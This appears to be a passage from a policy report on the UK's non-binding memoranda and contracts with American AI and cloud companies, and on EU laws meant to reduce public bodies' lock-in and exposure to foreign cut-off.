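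The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) is more specific. It lasts 36 months. British scientists are to get priority access to named research tools, such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, and the AI Security Institute is to get priority technical access to frontier models. DeepMind is based in London, but the memorandum is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

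| Agreement | What the company offers | What the company may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Work on AI tools for public services; safety research | A chance to try its models in public services |
| Google Cloud, July 2025 | Technical help; training for up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030 | A "visible position" in the public sector market |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Advice on using AI; more information for safety testers | Help finding public uses for its models and sites for infrastructure |
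| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access for scientists and safety testers; engineering support | Help with an automated laboratory and with choosing datasets |

All three memoranda are, by their own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. None sets a price or exit terms, gives the government a right to audit, or requires the company to give notice before withdrawing a model. DeepMind's promise of priority access comes closest to guaranteeing continued access, but DSIT could not sue if Google broke it.

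Most of these omissions are normal, because a memorandum begins a period of cooperation and a department would expect to settle price and exit terms in a later contract. They matter if officials come to rely on a company's models before signing that contract, or if the contract leaves out the same things.

The memoranda also make it hard to tell whether they have worked. In March 2026 an MP asked whether DSIT had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The minister named none in the reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister cited the published texts and work already under way, and added that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of weaknesses found with the AI Security Institute before releasing their models. Those fixes are a benefit, but they came from the institute's testing, which began before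 DSIT signed any of these memoranda.

### Google's offer of a way out of lock-in

DSIT described lock-in quite accurately when it announced its partnership with Google Cloud. The UK government's press release, *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of 'ball and chain' legacy*, describes suppliers that made it too difficult to move data to modern systems, and companies that raised prices while the taxpayer could not leave. Its remedy is to move the old systems to the cloud with Google's help, which it says will give public bodies "much more choice in future", but it does not discuss what leaving Google would involve. Treating the decision as a cloud migration drew attention to the old suppliers' power over the state and away from Google's.

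Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also presented the partnership as a source of bargaining power. He said hundreds of public bodies had been negotiating alone with big technology companies and would now have someone negotiating for all of them. But a government spokesperson told The Stack that the partnership contained no specific commercial agreement and fell outside the Procurement Act. Unlike the government's cloud discount agreements, which at least set minimum terms, the partnership set no price.

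A better argument for the deal is increased competition, which the spokesperson gave as a reason. The Stack found that Google had won £1 million of work under one version of the G-Cloud catalogue, compared with £365 million for Amazon Web Services. A government that depends heavily on one company gains from helping a smaller rival to compete. If departments can credibly threaten to move to Google, Amazon has to offer more to keep them.

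The free help could still become expensive. The Stack notes that the Guardian compared the partnership with the government's early dealings with Palantir, which first charged £1 in 2020 and won a £330 million contract for a National Health Service data platform in 2023. Palantir's case fits Klemperer's account of introductory offers, but the company won that contract in a competition, so the case does not prove that the low initial price decided the result. Google's offer looks modest so far, since the training is voluntary and uses an online platform that was already free.

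### From a pilot to 2,500 licences

The clearest example of a paid contract comes from the Ministry of Justice, which announced in October 2025 that 2,500 of its staff would get ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The government's press release, quoted in Kirkwood's *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (2025), said the plan had been "secured through OpenAI's ongoing partnership" with the ministry. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* says the plan followed a successful pilot that saved time on writing, legal work and document analysis.

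The Ministry of Justice held a competition under an existing framework agreement, with bids due by 8 September and the award on 25 September, according to its award notice (Ministry of Justice, 2025). The contract, the ministry's *Order Form for Competed Goods and Services*, calls this a mini-competition, and its "Implementation Plan" section reads "Pilot for winning solution in place." OpenAI's product could therefore be introduced without further work, while a rival that had not run a pilot would have had to start from scratch. The order form does not show whether this affected the scoring or whether other bidders had also run pilots.

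The ministry's contract is with CDW, a reseller, not OpenAI. The ministry redacted the specification, payment terms and user licence before publication, but the remaining text resolves some questions that the memoranda leave open.

| Subject | The three memoranda | Published parts of the Ministry of Justice contract |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Priority access for some users in DeepMind's only | No performance targets |
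| Price | Nothing | £844,175 for 2,500 licences in the first year |
| Exit | Nothing | Three months' notice, but only after the first year |
| Audit | Nothing | The ministry may inspect how the supplier handles personal data |
| Notice of withdrawal | Nothing | Nothing |

The price works out at £337.67 per licence. The order form also gives a ceiling of £6,753,400 for up to 10,000 licences and a second year, which is exactly 10,000 licences at that price for two years. The ceiling therefore includes no discount for buying four times as many licences and no price increase in the second year, although the ministry's redactions make it impossible to tell whether CDW has promised to hold the price.

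Leaving would cost the ministry little at this scale. It can let the contract lapse after a year. If it extends and then changes its mind, three months' notice would cost about £211,000 at the original number of licences, assuming it pays by the month. Staff would also have to learn another tool. The contract is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has locked the ministry in.

The data clauses show how foreign law can affect an ordinary purchase. The supplier must follow the ministry's instructions on personal data unless a law that binds it requires otherwise. If one does, the supplier must tell the ministry in advance, unless that law forbids it. The framework agreement's definition of "Law" determines whether this exception covers an American order. At the same time, OpenAI began to let business customers store their data in Britain, and the ministry was the first department to use the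 option, according to City AM's *UK justice ministry adopts ChatGPT to cut red tape*. OpenAI is still an American company when it stores data in Britain.

The Ministry of Justice has kept suppliers other than OpenAI. According to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, all its staff had Microsoft's Copilot Chat by autumn 2026, and it was still evaluating ChatGPT before deciding on wider use. The ministry can therefore compare OpenAI's next price with an alternative, but it has less protection against a cut-off because Microsoft is also American.

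Anthropic's memorandum led to work on GOV.UK, the government's main website. The Government Digital Service built a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in-house, testing it first with OpenAI's models and then moving to Anthropic's Claude. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) records the government's reply that it chooses models based on performance, security, data protection, cost and its own standards. DSIT had signed a memorandum with OpenAI by then, but this did not stop officials from preferring a competitor.

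A second project gives Anthropic a larger part. PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) reports that the company would help build an assistant for job seekers, the first in a planned set of tools for important moments in people's lives. The article gives no contract value. In a March answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a minister said that the pilot would end soon and that an evaluation would follow. Anthropic says the assistant guides people through government processes as well as answering questions. Such a system needs connections to many departments' services, so moving it to another supplier would probably be harder than moving a chatbot that only looks up web pages.

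### The promised AI bill

While the government was signing these agreements, it was also supposed to be preparing a law to regulate the same companies. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of firms developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for Parliament, the government said more vaguely that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Later that year ministers said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary agreements on safety testing into legal duties.

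Britain still had no such law when Schwab and colleagues closed their search in July 2026. That September, Anthropic declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the AI Security Institute, the kind of refusal the bill was meant to prevent. Yet in December a Foreign Office minister wrote that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". In the same answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister mentioned plans to discuss AI safety in the G20 group of large economies and a call by the prime minister for international agreement on four guardrails. The minister did not mention a British bill, but the question was about talks with the United States.

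Britain had mixed motives over the bill because it had become the companies' customer and partner, and this may be why it dropped the bill. DSIT signs the memoranda, promotes AI in public services, houses the AI Security Institute and would have been responsible for the bill. The institute also relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, so the government has a reason not to annoy them. Fortune (2025) raised the possibility that the institute's new research partnership with Google DeepMind could affect its objectivity in testing the company's models.

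The timing does not fit the claim well. The first press reports of a delay to the bill appeared in February 2025, the same month as the first memorandum and eight months before the Ministry of Justice contract began. According to those reports, ministers wanted to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration. Vice-President JD Vance had just warned an AI summit in Paris against excessive regulation, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute three days later, on the day DSIT published its agreement with Anthropic.

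Growth policy is at least as good an explanation. The government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, before it signed any of these memoranda, and the plan treats wider use of AI as a route to economic growth. A government that holds this view will sign agreements with AI companies and also hesitate to regulate them, so one policy could have produced both results without either causing the other.

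Parliament's timetable also explains some of the delay. A data bill went back and forth between the Commons and the Lords until June 2025 because peers wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. By then the press was reporting on a broader AI bill that would also cover copyright and would take at least another year. Still, a government with a large majority can usually find time for a bill it regards as urgent.

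Other parts of the state have been willing to act against much larger suppliers. In July 2026 the Treasury placed four American cloud companies under financial supervision, and in October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in business software. The public sector spends far more with these companies than with OpenAI or Anthropic, so being a customer does not by itself stop the state from regulating a supplier. However, the CMA is independent of ministers, and the Treasury was using a power that Parliament had already granted, so neither had to persuade a department to bring in a new law against companies it had partnered with.

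On this evidence, American pressure and the search for growth probably did most to delay the bill, and the partnerships at most reinforced a choice the government was already making. The case that the partnerships mattered would be stronger if internal papers showed officials weighing a duty on developers against the loss of a company's cooperation. Officials could become more likely to weigh this over time, because a government whose welfare and tax services run on Claude would have more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than one that is trying out a chatbot.

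The government has shown little interest in measuring that change. In December 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked how DSIT defined sovereign AI capability, what state it was in and how the department would track it. The technology secretary's reply (Kendall, 2025) defined this capability as having what Britain needs to become a global leader in AI. It listed spending, such as up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies and up to £100 million for AI hardware, but gave no measure of how far public services relied on foreign models.

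### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain's agreements with companies were part of a wider effort to stay close to the United States on technology. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, another non-binding memorandum, which covers AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy. The text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, commits the two sides to promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models" and to bring their AI testing institutes closer together. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expected the deal to influence how British law and regulation developed.

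On 11 December, the UK government (2025) said in a press release that the deal was "already delivering" and had helped to secure £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. The same day, DSIT published the DeepMind memorandum, in which Google promised to support the deal's aims. Within a week, the press reported that the United States had suspended the deal.

According to those reports, American officials thought Britain was moving too slowly on the broader trade agreement the two countries had reached in May. They wanted changes to food standards and other rules that keep out American goods, and they objected to Britain's digital services tax, a 2 per cent levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The text of the Tech Prosperity Deal made its operation depend on progress on the trade agreement.

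The American government was withholding cooperation on technology to get concessions on food and tax. This was closer to using technology as bargaining power than the withdrawal of Anthropic's models was, because in that case it asked foreign customers for nothing. But the threat was mild. No British department lost a service, and the companies' investments did not legally depend on the deal. Britain stood to lose joint research and easier relations between officials, which it could do without for a while.

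The deal's current status is uncertain. Leicht, who thought it pointed in the right direction, later called it stalled. In an answer in December 2026, the Foreign Office minister said that the two countries engage regularly on AI. The minister did not mention the deal, but the question had not asked about it.

### Canada's digital tax and the weight of goods exports

Canada faced stronger pressure over the same kind of tax. It had introduced a 3 per cent levy on large companies' digital revenues, backdated to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada said it would withdraw it, and the talks resumed.

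American technology companies gained most from this, but there is no sign that Canada gave way because it depended on their products. Trump threatened tariffs and did not mention cutting off cloud services or AI models. Canada exports roughly C$550 billion of goods a year to the United States, about three-quarters of its total goods exports. Its parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. If new tariffs had reduced exports to the United States by only 1 per cent, Canada would have lost C$5.5 billion a year in sales, almost four times the expected revenue from the tax. Lost sales are not the same as lost income, but the gap is large enough for the tariff threat alone to explain the decision.

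Britain sends about a sixth of its goods exports to the United States, and it kept its digital services tax when it agreed the trade deal in May 2025. Canada had more to lose from an interruption in trade and conceded more, as Hirschman's account would predict, but two cases are only suggestive. Canada also had to decide within days, because companies were about to receive the first bills for its tax, while Britain had been collecting its own since 2020.

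Britain did make concessions where it depended on the American market for particular goods. Kendall's letter to the committee describes an agreement that spares British medicines from American tariffs for three years, which protects exports worth over £5 billion a year. In return, Britain agreed to spend 25 per cent more on new medicines, at an expected cost of around £1 billion up to 2029. This concession is much larger and more definite than any Britain is known to have made because of its dependence on American AI.

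The United States therefore got nearly all its leverage over Canada, and much of its leverage over Britain, from their goods exports. Technology mattered more as something the United States was protecting than as a source of leverage. This could change if public services come to need American models as much as carmakers need American buyers. A supplier can also switch off a hosted model in hours, whereas a tariff takes months to do damage.

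A country that makes a concession to restart trade talks has no assurance that the other side will finish them. Despite Canada's concession, Trump broke off talks again in October 2025, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

### What a stronger agreement would contain

Leicht proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements with the main AI developers. Under each agreement, the government would buy capabilities for its own use on directly negotiated terms and obtain guarantees and conditions that apply when the country's companies make their own contracts with the developer. The agreements would cover both data-centre projects and access to models that run abroad. Leicht thinks existing agreements of this kind, such as those under OpenAI's Stargate programme of data centres, are mostly too limited to supply a whole economy.

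Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests a similar exchange in its work on how middle powers could obtain AI. A country would offer something the developers need, such as specialised hardware, energy or a research strength, in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Chatham House recommends that countries that choose to align with the United States sign agreements between governments setting out each side's obligations, guaranteed access, how data is treated and the conditions for suspension. It also advises these countries to keep enough technical staff to judge foreign systems. It advises countries that prefer to rely on several foreign suppliers to reserve money and negotiate alternative partnerships in advance, in case a main supplier restricts access.

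Britain's memoranda contain hardly any of this. A stronger agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI could set a pricing formula and require the company to give a year's notice before retiring a model that a public service uses, and to help with a move to a competitor. The department could also ask for the right to keep using an old version until the replacement has passed its tests. A company has the power to grant all of these terms, and a British court could award damages if the company broke them.

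A developer would want something in return. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wants to build a £2 billion data centre in Britain and faces a five-year wait for a grid connection. The government could shorten the wait if the company reserved 2 per cent of the capacity for public services at an agreed price. The reserve would represent £40 million of the investment, which the company might accept in order to start years earlier. The company could not move the building after construction, so it would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the government. Economists who study foreign-owned mines and oilfields call this the *obsolescing bargain*, because the investor's bargaining position weakens once it has sunk its money.

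The government would have to be careful about what it offered, because developers might value a promise of light regulation more than a grid connection. A minister who gave up the power to regulate in exchange for access to models would be making the deal that critics of the memoranda suspect.

### The assurance to the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has come closest to an exchange of this kind. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a partnership that includes a very large complex of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The UAE was to receive large numbers of advanced American chips and an "ironclad" assurance of continued access. In return it brought capital and cheap energy, agreed to invest in data centres in the United States, and accepted American security conditions on who may use the chips.

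Chatham House regards this as alignment from a position of strength and describes the UAE as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But it also calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. Junior partners have few options if that superpower's priorities change, and they may have to adopt its standards or lose access to technology from its rivals.

The first months justified some of that caution. Washington approved the first large exports of chips to the UAE only in the autumn of 2025, reportedly after months of discussion about when the Emirati investments in the United States would arrive. The assurance did not remove the need for an export licence. American officials could bargain again over each licence, and no independent court can make the United States issue one.

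Few countries could copy the terms. The UAE can direct state-controlled funds worth hundreds of billions of dollars towards American projects, while Britain has expensive electricity and a tight budget. Britain's best assets are probably its researchers and the AI Security Institute, whose tests developers find useful. However, Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing suggests that developers can manage without the tests.

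The UAE's assurance also concerns chips, which give a country more protection than access to a hosted model. If the United States stopped further deliveries, the chips already in Abu Dhabi could physically keep working, although American companies run much of the site and would have to obey an American order to stop running it. A country promised only access to Claude or ChatGPT would have nothing left if that access were cut off. A British agreement could reduce that risk by giving the government the right to take over its reserved share of a data centre and run a different model there. The government would then need engineers who could do this and a model that no American order could withdraw.

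## The European Union's switching rights and sovereignty levels

Britain's agreements with AI companies depend on goodwill, whereas the European Union has tried to manage dependence by law. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lowers switching costs by giving cloud customers a right to change supplier. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a second law, which would limit the cloud services that public bodies may buy, depending on where a supplier operates, who controls it and whose software it uses. This proposal is aimed at cut-off power and data-access power.

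According to the explanatory notes to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-European hyperscalers hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. EU companies' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

### A legal right to leave

The Data Act covers computing that customers rent on demand over a network, from basic storage to finished software. It applies to public and private customers, and suppliers must write its terms into their contracts.

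| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice | Two months at most |
| Move | Normally within 30 days; up to seven months if the supplier shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible |
| Collecting data after the move | At least 30 days |
| Switching charges | No more than the supplier's cost until 12 January 2027, then none |

During the move, the old supplier has to help, keep the service running and protect the customer's data. The customer may also extend the moving period once, for as long as it thinks it needs. Rijkswaterstaat had to go to court for something similar, but the Data Act would probably not have helped it, because the agency ran VMware's software on its own servers rather than as a cloud service.

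A supplier's technical duties depend on what it sells. A supplier that rents out basic computing and storage must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. A supplier that sells finished software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. Neither has to rebuild the customer's applications or hand over trade secrets.

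The switching rules have several exceptions. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the duties, including the ban on switching charges, and test versions are exempt from all of them. Providers can still charge a customer that uses two clouds side by side for the cost of moving data between them. The ban also does not cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a department that has committed to three years with one supplier may find it expensive to leave before then.

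In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would exempt most tailored software services under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 from the switching duties, though not from the ban on charges. It would also lighten the duties of smaller suppliers. The exemption would spare suppliers from renegotiating old contracts, but it would remove protection where public bodies may need it most, because customers with old, heavily tailored systems are often the most locked in.

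Even when fully in force, the Data Act removes only part of the cost of switching. In the invented example of a department that would pay £30 million to move, suppose £1 million of that is the old supplier's charges. Without those charges, the department would save money by leaving once the old supplier's price rose above £17.8 million a year, rather than £18 million. The open interfaces could eventually reduce the other £29 million, but that depends on suppliers adopting compatible standards.

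The Data Act does not name hosted AI models. A model that many customers rent over a network fits its definition of a cloud service fairly well, so a department could probably use the same rights to switch away from one. The department could take its documents, its questions and the model's answers, but not the trained parameters, which belong to the developer. It would have no right to keep a service that the supplier withdraws, so the Act would not have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June 2026.

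The European Commission concedes that the Data Act makes it possible to leave American suppliers but does not create more European ones to move to, and the Commission uses this as its main argument for the second law.

### Four levels of assurance

The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". In *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the law firm Hogan Lovells calls this system the most contested part of the proposal and traces its ideas to SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud services. The detailed criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

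| Test | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Supplier, equipment and customer data in the EU | Also staff, subcontractors and technical support | As level 2, with staff who are EU citizens | As level 3, but the data rule covers only sensitive data |
| Ownership and control | Foreign control allowed | Foreign control allowed if the supplier can block its effects | No foreign control, unless the Commission approves the country | No foreign control |
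| Software supply chain | No detailed test | List of components, code audits and a plan for replacing foreign software | As level 2 | No foreign control over how the software develops |
| Who checks | The supplier itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

Level 1 would exclude few large suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have European subsidiaries and data centres, and a public body may ask for its data to go elsewhere. One of the few obstacles for a foreign-owned supplier is that its home country cannot have a law, such as China's, that makes companies report software weaknesses to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them.

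American companies first run into difficulty at level 2. A foreign-controlled supplier must show that it has legal, technical and organisational measures to stop a foreign government from reading customers' data or disrupting the service. It must also show that its owner's control does not oblige it to carry out another country's sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them. Encryption and local staff help with the first requirement, but it is hard to see how a wholly owned Microsoft subsidiary could meet the second, because American law binds the parent company. Much will depend on how strictly auditors interpret "measures". If a separate board and a promise to go to court are enough, American companies could reach level 2 without making their customers much safer from a cut-off.

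At level 3, the Commission could approve foreign countries that meet six conditions, making their companies eligible for an audit. A country must have adequate data protection in the EU's judgement and no power to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law. It must have no power to force a supplier to disrupt its service or to enforce sanctions that European law does not accept, and nothing in place that impedes the supply of up-to-date technology. It must also keep its cloud market open to EU companies and give them equal access to its public contracts. The United States would fail at least the conditions on sanctions and technology under its present sanctions and export-control laws. Many friendly countries also have sanctions laws, so very few countries might qualify if the conditions were read strictly.

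Level 4 also tests who controls the software. The supplier must show that no foreign company can materially influence a component's technical development, security fixes or long-term survival. Open-source software could pass if Europeans can maintain it, but a European data centre running Microsoft's software could not.

The proposal covers hosted AI because it defines cloud services to include access to AI systems that someone else runs remotely. But the definition excludes the AI system itself and its underlying model. A European company could therefore run an American model in a European data centre and have the service assessed mainly on its location, ownership and other software. A company that merely forwarded questions to a data centre in Virginia would fail even level 1, unless the public body had asked for that arrangement.

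Suppliers would apply for recognition in the country of their main European establishment. That country's authority would have 60 days to assess the application, and authorities in other countries would then have another 60 days to object. The Commission would settle disputes. This process would give other countries some protection if one authority is too generous to a large local employer. Suppliers at levels 2 to 4 would choose and pay their own auditors, subject to rules on independence, and renew the audit every year.

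### Who would have to assess dependence

Public bodies would have to buy services of at least level 1 for ordinary work. For work that helps to preserve "public order", they would need level 2, 3 or 4. Such work could include defence, border control, policing and justice, as well as activities in critical sectors such as energy and health. The Commission expects most public services would not need the highest levels.

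National governments would decide which sovereignty level each activity needs. Each government would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the law taking effect and repeat it every two years. It would have to consider how sensitive the data are, what effects unlawful foreign access or an interruption would have, and whether to spread its purchases across several suppliers. The Commission would set the method and could impose a different level if it found a government's choice inadequate.

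This would close much of the gap left by ordinary procurement, in which no one has to ask whether a foreign government could stop a service. But the assessment covers bargaining power less fully. Although the proposal's preamble lists coercion through lock-in, embargoes, sanctions and "monopoly pricing" as a danger, the factors that governments must consider do not include price or the cost of leaving. A ministry could therefore complete every step without learning what a supplier could charge it at the next renewal.

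If an assessment showed that a public body was using an unsuitable service, the body would have at most twelve months to move. The International Criminal Court took almost that long to replace its office software alone, and Rijkswaterstaat expected to need two to three years to replace VMware. A government that foresaw a difficult move would also have a reason to give the activity a lower sovereignty level.

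Buyers could escape the requirements in three cases: if no recognised service or reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would mean "disproportionate cost". The proposal gives no figure for disproportionate cost. Many public bodies could keep their current suppliers if that exception is read generously, but a narrow reading would force some into bad purchases.

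The proposal would also let the Commission buy cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of national and local authorities, which would give a small town some of the bargaining power of a much larger customer. Public bodies could share spare capacity in their own data centres at cost through a "EuroCloud Federation".

None of this binds ministries yet, because the proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Either can demand changes. The Commission's budget plan has a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. If the law took effect at the start of 2028, governments would finish their first assessments by early 2029, and the last required moves could continue into 2030. By then, ministries will have signed several more years of contracts under the current rules.

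### The Commission's own cloud purchase

The Commission had already tried out similar criteria as a buyer. In April 2026 it awarded a tender, worth up to €180 million over six years, to supply EU institutions and agencies with cloud services. Bidders first had to reach a minimum level of assurance on each of eight objectives. They then received a sovereignty score, a weighted average across the same objectives.

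| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, including ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology, including openness | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

An average lets strengths in one area make up for weaknesses in another. A bidder with half marks on law and supply chain and full marks on everything else would still score 85 out of 100. Exposure to foreign law alone could lower a bidder's score by at most ten points. Therefore, only the minimum levels prevent a company with low energy use and good security from winning despite serious exposure to a foreign government. The proposed law drops the averaging and requires a service to pass every test for a level.

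The Commission chose four winners. The French company Scaleway and STACKIT, the cloud business of the German retail group Schwarz, each bid alone. Luxembourg's Post Telecom bid with the French companies OVHcloud and Clever Cloud. The Belgian operator Proximus led a group that included the AI developer Mistral and S3NS, a venture of Google and the French defence company Thales.

Whether S3NS counts as sovereign depends on the definition. Thales owns most of the company, which operates under French law but runs on Google's cloud technology. Under the proposed law, S3NS could pass the ownership test at level 3 if Google's rights did not amount to control. It would also have to block any remote features that could disrupt the service, have critical code audited and keep a plan for replacing Google's software. It would be very unlikely to reach level 4, because Google decides how that software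 develops.

There is a reasonable case for including it. A ministry gets a service close to Google's own without Google's staff running it. If the US government barred Google from supplying updates, the existing software could keep working for a while, which a customer of an ordinary hosted service could not expect. But the software would gradually become less secure, and S3NS would have to replace the software its business is built on while customers still depended on it.

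By choosing four winners, the Commission kept some competition for later orders. But the tender is worth at most €30 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the Home Office plans to pay AWS annually under its next contract. European companies have shown that they can win under such criteria, but not that they could take over the workloads of ministries across Europe.

### What "sovereign" products change

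Governments that want more control can already choose from a large market of sovereignty products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University study by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), examines the main sovereignty products of five American companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI) and reviews a selection of smaller firms around the world. It uses public information, mainly the companies' own announcements, and for the five American companies it generally counts only projects presented as a matter of sovereignty.

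By June 2026 they had found Nvidia "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries and 18 projects under OpenAI's programme for governments. They sorted the cloud products into three groups:

| Type of cloud | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the American company with extra controls | Data stay in a chosen region; customers can hold the encryption keys | American ownership, operation and legal exposure |
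| Run by a local partner | A local company controls staff access and answers to local law | American software and updates |
| Disconnected from the company's network | The service can continue if the connection is cut | Possible reliance on the company for maintenance and new versions |

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud does not fit this scheme neatly. It is separate from AWS's global network, and staff living in the EU run it, but AWS owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this arrangement gives weaker legal protection than a partner-run service.

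They conclude that the American products often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. A country that builds an Nvidia data centre gets computing power at home, which some local developers had never had, but moving to a rival's chips would mean rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI's partners get models adapted to their language and needs, but they cannot inspect or change the underlying system. A government can also lose a project without any order from Washington, as happened in Britain when OpenAI shelved a data-centre project on its own initiative.

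Smaller suppliers elsewhere give customers more choice but also depend on foreign technology. Many adapt American open-weight models to local languages, and nearly all need chips designed by Nvidia or made by Taiwan's TSMC. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, wants to build an Australian model on Nvidia chips. Most of these companies use "sovereign" to describe where a system runs and under whose law, not where its parts come from.

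The study describes the market usefully, but it is weaker evidence of how well the products work. The researchers did not test whether a disconnected cloud keeps running, and announcements do not show how many customers use a product or what they pay. The study mostly omits classified systems, which may offer the strongest protection. Stanford's institute has also received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. The institute says that funders had no say in the work, and its findings are not flattering to them. Readers might be more cautious about the advice that governments should accept some reliance on American suppliers, though that advice also follows from the shortage of alternatives.

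### Cost and quality

The most practical objection to the EU's proposal is that public bodies would pay more for worse services. Meinhardt and colleagues report that sovereign versions of American clouds cost more and are harder to run than standard ones. European companies are smaller, and the CMA found in Britain that large cloud companies have lower average costs. If many ministries had to move to level 3 within the same year, they would depend on a handful of qualified European suppliers instead of three American companies, and those suppliers could also raise their prices.

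Chavez argues that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return and fall behind in the meantime. The loss could be large in AI, because a department that has to use last year's model misses real improvements in its work.

The European Commission answers that the strictest rules would cover only limited areas and that buyers could claim an exemption if the cost were disproportionate. It also expects public bodies to save money through faster purchasing and lower total costs for computer systems. These savings are less certain than the costs, because auditors, separate staff and duplicate systems have to be paid for immediately, while lower prices depend on new competitors appearing. The exemptions are a better answer to concerns about cost, but the more public bodies use them, the less the law will reduce dependence.

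Any higher price is partly an insurance premium. Suppose, with invented figures, that a qualifying service would cost a police force €2 million a year more than its present service, and that losing the present service without a replacement would cost €100 million. On those figures alone, the extra price is worth paying only if the chance of such a loss is above 2 per cent a year. The same premium would make no sense for a library's website, because the loss would be far smaller. Sorting workloads by level is therefore sensible, provided governments do not treat every office as critical.

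### Security or protection for European companies

American critics see the levels as a way to reserve public contracts for European firms. Chavez thinks some European sovereignty measures are protectionist. Under the test Chavez proposes, the levels would be industrial policy rather than a measure of trust if American services operating under binding promises from Washington still could not qualify.

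The Commission says its proposal remains open to foreign suppliers and relies on an exception for public order in the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing. Foreign companies could compete at levels 1 and 2, and at level 3 if their country qualified. A separate rule would require buyers of innovative cloud and AI services to give credit for European technology. The Commission suggests limiting this credit to 15 points out of 120, and it may not decide the result.

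Both aims are fairly explicit in the proposal. One of its two legal bases is the EU's power to support industry, and one of its measures of success is the share of cloud revenue that European suppliers earn. Two of the six conditions for approving a foreign country concern market access for European companies, which is unrelated to whether that country could cut off services to a hospital. Still, helping domestic suppliers can improve a buyer's outside option. A security rule can benefit local firms without being a pretext, but governments should expect those firms to lobby for stricter levels than the risks justify.

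### What ownership rules cannot reach

The proposed tests do not cover chips, because the annexes exclude hardware. The Commission had little choice, since almost no AI services would have qualified under a rule against American-designed chips. The omission matters more over several years, when a data centre needs to expand or replace its chips, than in an immediate cut-off.

The exclusion of AI models is more serious. A service could meet the ownership test at level 4 while offering a model that an American developer trains, licenses and updates. The European host would need a copy of the parameters to keep the model running after a cut-off, and even with one, doing so might be unlawful. The Commission's response is to build alternatives. A companion proposal would support European chips, and the EU would at least match the computing power that member states give to approved frontier AI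 projects, as far as its own capacity allows. That might eventually produce a European model good enough to switch to, but it offers little to a ministry choosing a model now.

Chavez objects more broadly that the US government holds the power to cut off services and the power to access data, so changing a supplier's owner does not remove either. The government can still apply both to a European-owned service through its American inputs or subcontractors.

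The objection is strongest against a test that considers only ownership. The Commission's tests also cover subcontractors, staff access and software, and a service that met all of them at level 4 would give American authorities much less to act on. Chavez accepts that ownership rules are among the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation. The Commission argues that the sovereign products of foreign suppliers do not solve the central problem, because foreign laws still apply to them. Both sides agree that an American company's promises cannot exempt it from American law, but they disagree about whether Europe should change its suppliers or ask the American government to restrain itself.

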